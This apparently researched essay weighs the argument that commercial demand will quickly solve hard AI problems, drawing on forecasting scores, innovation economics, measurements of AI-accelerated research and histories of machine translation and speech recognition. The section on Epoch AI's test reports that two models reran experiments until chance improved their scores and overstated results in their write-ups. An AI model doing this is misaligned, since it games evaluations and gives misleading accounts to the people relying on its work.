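# Will commercial incentives quickly solve hard AI problems? The argument and the record of near-term predictions

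## The argument from commercial demand and how to test it

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that researchers will solve a hard problem within one to three years because a solution would be worth a lot of money. This is the demand argument, and it usually supports a short-horizon prediction, a dated claim that something will happen within about three years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made a short-horizon prediction when he said that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge after deployment without losing old ones. Language models at the time could not do this because their developers froze their weights before release.

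Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the commercial argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. If learning on the job became a real bottleneck, Kokotajlo said, the companies would put far more effort into it, and there was a strong chance that "the huge amount of money and research" would overcome such obstacles in the next decade, maybe in 2030, maybe in 2035. This is a careful version of the argument. Kokotajlo gave a 30% or 40% chance that current methods would peter out over the next few years, and a 10% to 20% chance of a much longer wait because nobody has good enough ideas, whatever the investment. The argument becomes a far stronger claim if it drops these hedges and shortens the decade to a year or two.

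### From demand to a dependable product

Written out in full, the demand argument has these premises:

1. A solution would be worth a great deal of money.
2. Firms see this and spend on the problem.
3. The spending raises the amount of useful research.
4. The researchers find a method.
5. The method works outside the laboratory, at a price and a level of reliability that customers accept.
6. All of this happens by the stated date.

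Evidence is easiest to find for the first item on the list. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains what a solution would be worth to an AI company. A customer can now start a software project with one company's model, finish it with a rival's, and lose nothing by switching. Once a model has spent months learning the customer's business, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier could raise its prices. That is a good reason to expect AI companies to spend money on the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a model.

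Expecting spending to produce a method requires an assumption about inventors, which the economist Jacob Schmookler made explicit in work on patents in the 1950s and 1960s. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, sets out Schmookler's two premises: the ability to invent is widespread, flexible and responsive to profit, and a bigger market draws more inventive activity, partly because it pays better and partly because more inventive people encounter the problem. The argument depends heavily on that flexibility. If only a hundred people can do useful work on a problem, and training more takes years, then a tenfold budget will mostly raise their pay.

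A method can also exist without being a product. Researchers at Google built an experimental model called HOPE, designed to reduce forgetting, and it beat standard designs on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Google's flagship model at the time had an estimated trillion. Transformer also reported that Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings.

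### How likely steps make an unlikely whole

If we treat the date as a condition on the other five premises and give each an 80% chance of coming true in time, given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all five come true in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So a person could find every step of the argument likely and still have good reason to bet against its conclusion. Even certainty about the value and the spending would raise the total only to 51%, with the other three steps still at 80%. And if the method has only a 30% chance of turning up in time, the chance that all five premises come true in time can't exceed 30%, however likely the others are.

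The proviso "given that the ones above it have" is essential because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last term can be replaced with P(B) only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the other. If the five steps all succeed or all fail together, each can have an 80% chance and the whole has an 80% chance too. Success at one step can also make another less likely, for instance if a rushed method is the kind that breaks down outside the laboratory, and then the chance that all five succeed can drop below 33%. For AI, at least one common cause is plausible. Kokotajlo argued that AI systems good enough to do AI research would speed up the entire process, so a forecaster who expects such systems soon should not treat the five steps as independent.

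The statistician Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015. As *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers left him a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 75%. Trump's four wins had shown that the original picture of the race was wrong, which should have raised the later probabilities. This adjustment is hard to make in advance, when the early wins are only hypothetical.

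Silver's final stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. Stages that look necessary can often be bypassed. For example, if two approaches to an AI problem each have a 33% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67 × 0.67, or 55%. Sceptics may also be tempted to make a forecast look foolish by dividing it into more steps, which works because people avoid giving extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%.

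The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same article, concludes that nobody should reason in stages at all, which seems too strong. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as they are conditional and the steps are necessary. Writing out the steps also lets two people see where they disagree, which they could not see from their overall percentages alone.

### Eventually, by a date, and because of demand

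Someone who calls a problem too valuable to stay unsolved may mean that researchers will solve it eventually, that they will solve it by a certain date, or that they will solve it because of the money. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim that hard AI problems will eventually be solved is the easiest to defend, since no finite wait can refute it. Part of Kokotajlo's case for it rests on the record of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, rather than on money. Over the past decade or so, prestigious experts kept naming things that deep learning could not do, and a few years later it did them. A claim about when the problems will be solved needs more support. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning among several problems in fundamental research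 and argues that the time each will take is hard to predict. That is a fair objection to a confident "by 2026" and equally to a confident "not before 2040".

Medicine shows that strong demand can go unmet for centuries. People have always wanted to survive, to be free of pain and to keep their children alive. Yet, as Mokyr (1997) points out in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, by 1850 humanity could understand, avoid or cure diseases little better than in the time of Galen, a physician of the second century. Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination in 1798, and it took almost another century to conquer a second disease in the same way. Someone in Galen's time who predicted eventual success against infectious disease would have been right, but only after some seventeen centuries. Demand had hardly changed over that period, so it cannot explain why the cures came when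 they did. Mokyr attributes the timing to knowledge, drawing on the economist Nathan Rosenberg's point that demand can produce an invention only where the technical capability already exists. The case shows that demand is not enough, but it is a poor guide to how long any AI problem will take, because doctors before 1850 had nothing like a modern AI company's research staff or its fast experiments.

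Demand does affect what people invent. Schmookler compared up to 23 industries over periods between 1936 and 1950 and found that differences in their investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in how many patented capital goods, such as machines, inventors produced for them. When Scherer repeated the exercise with the patents of 443 large American corporations across 245 industries, the figure fell to 54%, and for new materials it was between 15% and 20%. Demand still mattered, but much less than Schmookler had found. Scherer also found a significant role for technological opportunity, roughly the richness of the knowledge that inventors in a field can draw on. Patent counts are also limited as evidence for the demand argument because they include only the inventions that people managed to make, so they can't be used to measure how often a lucrative market failed to produce one.

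David Mowery and Rosenberg raised a similar complaint in 1979, in a review of studies that credited innovation to demand. According to *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, AcaWiki's summary of the review, they objected that some studies had selected their cases by outcome and others had confused the spread of an invention with its creation. They concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient. The size of the commercial reward alone is therefore poor evidence of when a problem will be solved.

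### What makes a prediction testable

Checking a prediction requires a date, a performance threshold and someone to judge whether a system has reached it. Many of the AI forecasts that Jessica Taylor collects and scores in *2025 in AI predictions* lack at least one of these. In 2024, Elon Musk forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". This gives a date but no threshold, and Taylor could only mark it mostly false, noting that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate.

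Michael Druggan made a prediction that is easier to judge by betting on it. On 31 December 2030, a third person, known online as @littmath, will decide whether AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. Druggan receives $1,000 if it has and pays $1,000 if it hasn't. "Interesting" is vague, but that matters much less with a named judge. A forecast can also set a threshold so concrete that almost anyone could judge it. In a forecast that Taylor records, Patel describes an AI that does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel gives this an even chance of happening by 2028.

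In a testable prediction, "solved" means that a system has reached a stated threshold under stated conditions. "In a satisfying way" states neither, and for continual learning the choice of threshold could decide whether the prediction counts as correct. A forecaster who chooses the threshold after the deadline can count a failed prediction as a success. A strict reading requires the model's weights (its parameters) to change as it works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes a rival view that a model may be able to learn a job without such updates if it can keep six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), but he doubts that this would be enough. A still looser reading requires only that a model keep written notes between sessions, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects that sort of memory to become quite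 useful over 2026 and 2027.

### Scoring probabilities and delays

Aidan McLau gave a probability of 60% to the claim that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2025. Taylor marks the prediction false. But a 60% forecast leaves 40% for failure, so a single miss says little about how good a forecaster McLau is. The way to find out is to gather many forecasts and look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 60%, about six in ten occur. (Published forecasts are a skewed sample of what people believe, which complicates any such count.)

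Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. Someone who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. The score for one forecast is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores are averaged across forecasts, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. McLau's 60% forecast scored 0.36. Someone who makes ten predictions at 90% and sees three come true averages 0.57, more than twice the score from saying 50% every time.

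*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains that squaring the gap rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas stating 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.25. In general, with a true belief p and a stated probability f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. If the penalty were the plain distance between f and o, this forecaster would do best to say 100%.

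Brier scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after adjusting for difficulty. If one event in five happens, a forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.16 without any insight into particular cases. The benchmark ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On it, Kučinskas and colleagues reported 0.086 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.103 for the best language models of the time.

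The Brier score does not depend on how late an event was. At the end of 2024, a commentator called teortaxesTex predicted that a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor scores this as false but close, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. If the model had arrived thirty years late, the Brier score would have been the same. The overrun ratio measures lateness by dividing the time an event actually took by the time predicted for it. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. Here the forecaster allowed nine months and the model took between nine and twelve, so the ratio is between 1 and 1.33.

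If a prediction has not come true yet, we can calculate only a minimum ratio. For example, if someone said in December 2024 that a problem would take one year to solve, and it is still unsolved in December 2026, the ratio is at least 2 and grows with every month it stays unsolved. Leaving such cases out makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose that four of ten one-year predictions came true exactly on time and six are still open after three years. The average ratio is 1 for the four that came true and at least 2.2 for all ten. The average for all ten could be far higher, since some of the six may never come true.

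## How demand becomes research effort and what the effort yields

### Profit steers research

Economists use the term induced innovation for the idea that expected profit steers research. John Hicks gave an early version in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when labour becomes expensive compared with machinery, inventors look for ways to save labour. The idea is hard to test because a good invention also creates its own market. If a class of drugs has high sales and many new products, for example, the sales may have attracted the research or resulted from it.

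Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by looking at changes in the American population between 1970 and 2000. People of different ages use different drugs, and the large generation born after the Second World War grew older regardless of what drug companies did. To estimate the potential market for each category of drug, Acemoglu and Linn held each age group's pattern of drug use fixed and let only the size and income of the groups change. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs in that category, and with 4% to 6% more drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States.

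Pierre Dubois and colleagues used newer data and different methods in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015) and found that 1% growth in a market leads to only about 0.23% more new drugs. If a market grows by 5%, the 2004 estimate implies over 20% more new drugs and the 2015 estimate about 1% more. The higher estimate can't hold for large changes, since it implies that doubling a market would bring sixteen times as many new drugs.

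Even so, both teams found that inventions increase with market size, which supports the demand argument's claim that money attracts research. But they counted new drugs across whole categories, and a company can respond to a bigger market for heart drugs with a slightly better heart drug. The counts don't show that a large market leads to a cure for any particular disease, let alone by a particular year.

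### What extra effort buys

Growth economists describe the yield of research with an idea production function. Charles Jones used this form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing knowledge)^φ

Research effort is the number of people working on the problem, or the equivalent. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of new ideas changes with effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is below 1, they find less than twice as many, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if knowledge makes the next idea easier to find, as better computers do by speeding up experiments, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas, leaving only hard ones. The constant covers everything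 else, including how difficult the field is.

Suppose a problem would take ten years to solve at the current level of effort, ignoring the growth of knowledge in the meantime. If companies double the effort and λ is 1, the work takes five years. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and the work takes about seven years. Cutting ten years to one requires ten times the effort if λ is 1 and a hundred times the effort if λ is 0.5. No one has a good estimate of λ for continual learning or any other single AI problem, so anyone who predicts a date from spending has to guess it.

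The example also assumes that the problem takes a known amount of work, like digging a tunnel. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, ten years is at best an average over many possible outcomes, and the extra effort allows more attempts.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues measured how the yield of research has changed. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They divided total research spending at chip makers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers, so that paying the same researchers more did not count as more research. By 2014, keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had halved about every ten years.

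Chip density doubled about 21 times over four decades, and each doubling took only around 15% more research than the one before. Demand for chips funded this growth in research, which makes Moore's law one of the best cases for the demand argument. But the chip industry was refining a manufacturing process that already worked, so its record is a poor guide to how long it takes to find a new method.

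### Solar panels and Alzheimer's drugs

Solar power also improved steadily for decades. In 1954, Bell Labs built a practical silicon cell that turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Max Roser, in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), puts the price of solar modules at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Part of that relationship exists because lower prices led people to install more panels.

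In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) studied why solar modules became cheaper. They concluded that public and private research contributed most between 1980 and 2012, with economies of scale nearly as important after 2001. They also gave much of the credit to government policies that created a market, because a growing market gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories. Demand therefore did encourage research, but much of that demand came from subsidies.

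Alzheimer's disease offered drug companies a huge market without any subsidy. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (2014) counted 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one of the compounds. *The costs of developing treatments for Alzheimer's disease* (2022) estimated that companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical development since 1995. The drug lecanemab later had modest success. It doesn't stop or reverse the disease, but *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) reported that patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

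Solar engineers started with a device that worked and had to make it cheaper. Drug companies had no drug that slowed Alzheimer's, and many of them pursued the same hypothesis, that clumps of a protein called amyloid drive the disease. Teams that rely on the same uncertain hypothesis tend to fail together, which can make λ low.

Feedback was also far slower for the drug companies. An engineer can measure a new solar cell's output the same day, while a late-stage Alzheimer's trial can take a year and a half and require more than a thousand patients. If the trial fails, the researchers may not know whether the hypothesis was wrong or they treated the patients too late. A mediocre solar cell could also earn money on a satellite, which helped pay for the next improvement, while a drug that does no better than a placebo earns nothing.

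AI experiments usually take hours or weeks, so in that respect a hard AI problem is more like solar power than Alzheimer's. Researchers have a working method to improve for some AI problems but not others. Solar power and Alzheimer's were picked for their contrasting outcomes, so they suggest what to ask about an AI problem but can't provide a success rate. Solar power also gives little support to short-term predictions, because a module still cost $106 per watt 22 years after the Bell Labs cell.

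### What AI companies spend

AI companies have far more money than the Alzheimer's researchers had. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That one company's spending for one year would be nearly five times the Alzheimer's total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

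It is much harder to find out how much of this money goes to any single hard problem. Alphabet's $205 billion pays mostly for chips and buildings, which are used to serve customers and train the next ordinary model as well as to run experiments. OpenAI publishes more than most companies about its research staff, but only by broad area. For example, the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. A company with Alphabet's budget would spend $205 million a year on continual learning if it put in 0.1% of that budget, and about $2 billion if it put in 1%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Even if λ is only 0.5, that tenfold uncertainty about effort makes about a threefold difference to the expected pace.

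### AI systems as researchers

Research effort has so far come from people, who take years to train. If AI systems can do the research, a company can add effort by buying more chips. Better AI then speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Chip makers had a weak version of this loop, since they used computers to design new chips, but solar engineers and Alzheimer's researchers had almost nothing like it. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the history of other technologies applies to AI.

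The most detailed measurement of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

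The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

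METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the rest, but it thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

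Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That finding weighs against the natural suspicion that a company would exaggerate its progress before selling shares to the public.

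Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they would be compatible with only a doubling of progress. Suppose half of a ten-hour research job is writing code, and AI makes only that half 12 times as fast. The job then takes about 5.4 hours, and it could never take less than five. Researchers can respond by doing more of the work that AI speeds up, so the real limit is less strict. Thomas Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the gain is more than twofold, though others at METR disagree.

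### Task success at OpenAI and an index at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose the tasks, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what they delegated.

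The effect on OpenAI's models looks much smaller than the growth in agent activity. The technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agent activity rose elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch index, only 1.17 times Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on the original. Some of the recent agent work may show results only in later models.

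OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. The exceptions came from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes a pre-training researcher whose main idea began to work well only after Codex, the company's coding agent, suggested a change.

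In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research, according to another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The lab surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month after. The later pace was 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation could easily have produced it. This is weak evidence for a speed-up but not evidence against one. A true ratio of 1.3 would fall within the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. The lab's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more investment and computing power.

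Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the index because it is general and he has products to sell. The October data ended before some of the work he had in mind, so both statements could be true.

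### Whole research projects

Helping researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can carry out a project from first idea to final result. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It judged their work against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

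Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. It appeared to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company that used such work would have to pay people to check all of it.

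The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, which still did not match it, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, not only having one. This test covers a single problem, and Owen and Bye stress that current models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. But the two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also give early evidence that agents can't yet do such research, although agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

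### Why the measurements differ

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that can't run a project alone can still double the speed of someone who can. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on short tasks and can't be converted into a rate of progress. The growth ratios of about 1.9 at Anthropic, 1.3 at Google DeepMind and 1.2 at OpenAI do describe progress, but they come from three different indices with different starting dates, and METR's figure includes unreleased models. Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than its rivals, but we can't tell from these data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI make a similar complaint about the whole debate over how far AI could speed up its own development, and call for more experiments.

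A short-horizon prediction depends heavily on whether the speed-up continues. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of research on some problem and the pace then stays there. Six years of work at the old pace would take three, and twenty years of work would take ten. If the pace instead keeps doubling, to 2, 4 and 8 times the old rate in successive years, researchers get through fourteen years' worth of work in three. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident. OpenAI was more cautious in September, naming computing power and the tasks hardest to automate as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

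The speed-up may also be smaller for the problems that people most want solved. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a developer can tell quickly whether a model has improved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messier work. Naam's evidence is that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolating the trend in METR's benchmark results would predict.

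## Machine translation, speech recognition and expert systems before 2012

For much of the twentieth century, governments and companies paid for AI research without a method that worked. Buyers wanted machine translation, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) long before dependable products existed. These cases are famous partly because they took so long, so they can illustrate how forecasts go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

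### Translating Russian in 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed an audience in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules, and used numerical tags on the words to determine when to apply a rule. For example, the Russian *gyeneral mayor* has to become "major general", so *gyeneral* carried the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the program came to a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

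Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, admitted nobody could yet put a Russian book into a computer and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. He thought translating scientific and technical writing might take as many as 100 rules. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating machine in the same period, according to a New York Times report that Hutchins (1994) reprinted.

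The demonstration was narrower than it looked. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the rules considered only neighbouring words and chose between at most two English equivalents. The sample contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences. The sentences that most impressed journalists were on subjects other than chemistry, and they worked because the team had written dictionary entries specially for them. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, Dostert's team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned the method from which he had extrapolated.

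### What ALPAC found

American agencies spent $19.8 million on machine translation research over roughly the next decade. That figure comes from *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee the National Academy of Sciences set up to advise those agencies. The Defense Department paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation (NSF) $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The CIA also passed some money through the NSF, including $65,000 of Georgetown's first $100,000 grant.

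ALPAC defined machine translation as turning a text into a useful translation without any human translating or editing. It found that nobody had done this for general scientific text or was close to doing so. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which made it slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

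ALPAC also questioned whether machine translation was needed. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Americans spent only about $22 million a year on translation. On these figures, the first premise of the demand argument was weak, as were the later ones. But the committee measured demand at the prices human translators charged. Free, instant translation later attracted hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never have hired a translator.

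Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, gave the committee a better forecast than Dostert's. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but he said it required basic knowledge that researchers didn't have, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon they could get it.

Funding agencies had been losing confidence in machine translation and cutting funds for four or five years before the ALPAC report, according to Nelson (1967). The Air Force's figures only partly fit this account. Its spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964. ALPAC nevertheless has a reputation for having killed the field. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* describes an abrupt end to funding after the report and says that the NSF ignored machine translation until 1985. On either account, funding continued well past Dostert's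 deadline. ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it.

### Speech recognition and the statistical method

Telephone companies wanted machines that could understand callers, and offices wanted machines that could take dictation. In 1952, Bell Labs built a device that could recognise spoken digits once engineers had adjusted it to the speaker's voice. In a letter published in 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He thought the potential rewards were attracting money that the science didn't justify.

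In 1971, the Defense Department's research agency set a narrower goal of building, within five years, a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976, for an overrun ratio of 1. But Harpy accepted only certain sentence patterns on one narrow subject and ran far too slowly for live use, so meeting the goal did not give buyers a product.

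Many early systems relied on rules about sounds and grammar that experts wrote by hand. In the 1970s, James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and a team under Frederick Jelinek at IBM developed a statistical approach instead. Given a recording A, the computer looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that someone would say those words at all. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so the first term can't separate them. If "their house" is a thousand times as common in ordinary text, the system chooses it because of the second term. Researchers estimated both terms from recordings and text, so they could improve the system by collecting more data instead of writing another rule for every exception.

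The usual measure of progress in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. IBM's error rate on recorded telephone conversations between strangers fell from 43% in 1995 to about 15% in 2004. Microsoft researchers reported in 2011 that replacing one component of a statistical system with a deep neural network cut errors by a third on a similar test. By 2016 Microsoft had reached about 6%, roughly the rate of professional transcribers on the same recordings.

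JIPDEC (1982), a report by a government-backed Japanese computing centre, forecast that a new kind of computer, which people would talk to in everyday language, would appear in about ten years and be widely used in the 1990s. Dragon Systems released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997, after 15 years, which gives an overrun ratio of 1.5. But users had to train the program and speak clearly. If the threshold is transcribing casual conversation as well as a professional does, it took 34 years and the ratio is 3.4.

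Speech recognition fits the demand argument better than translation does. Commercial laboratories and military programmes paid for much of the statistical work, and academic research on neural networks led to most of the later improvement.

Speech researchers also gave translation its first successful general method. In the late 1980s, IBM's team applied its speech recognition method to translation, replacing the recording with a French sentence and looking for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. The team estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages. Google launched Google Translate, a free statistical translation service, in 2006. By 2012, a phone running it could translate the 1954 sentences in about ten seconds, according to CIO. Google began replacing the statistical system with neural networks in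 2016.

If the 2006 service was the first to give useful translations of general text without an editor, Dostert's five-year prediction took 52 years to come true, an overrun ratio of about 10, or about 17 for his more hopeful three years. A more generous date is 1970, when the Air Force began using Systran, a rule-based program whose rough output let analysts scan Russian documents. That brings the ratio for the five-year prediction down to 3.2, though Systran hardly covered "several languages" at that point. The statistical and neural methods both came from outside the programme that Dostert's demonstration had helped to start.

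### Rules that experts wrote by hand

In the 1980s many companies took up expert systems, whose rules have an if-then form. A toy version for repairing cars might have five:

1. If the engine won't turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the engine won't turn and the headlights are bright, the starter motor is faulty.
3. If the battery is flat and over five years old, replace it.
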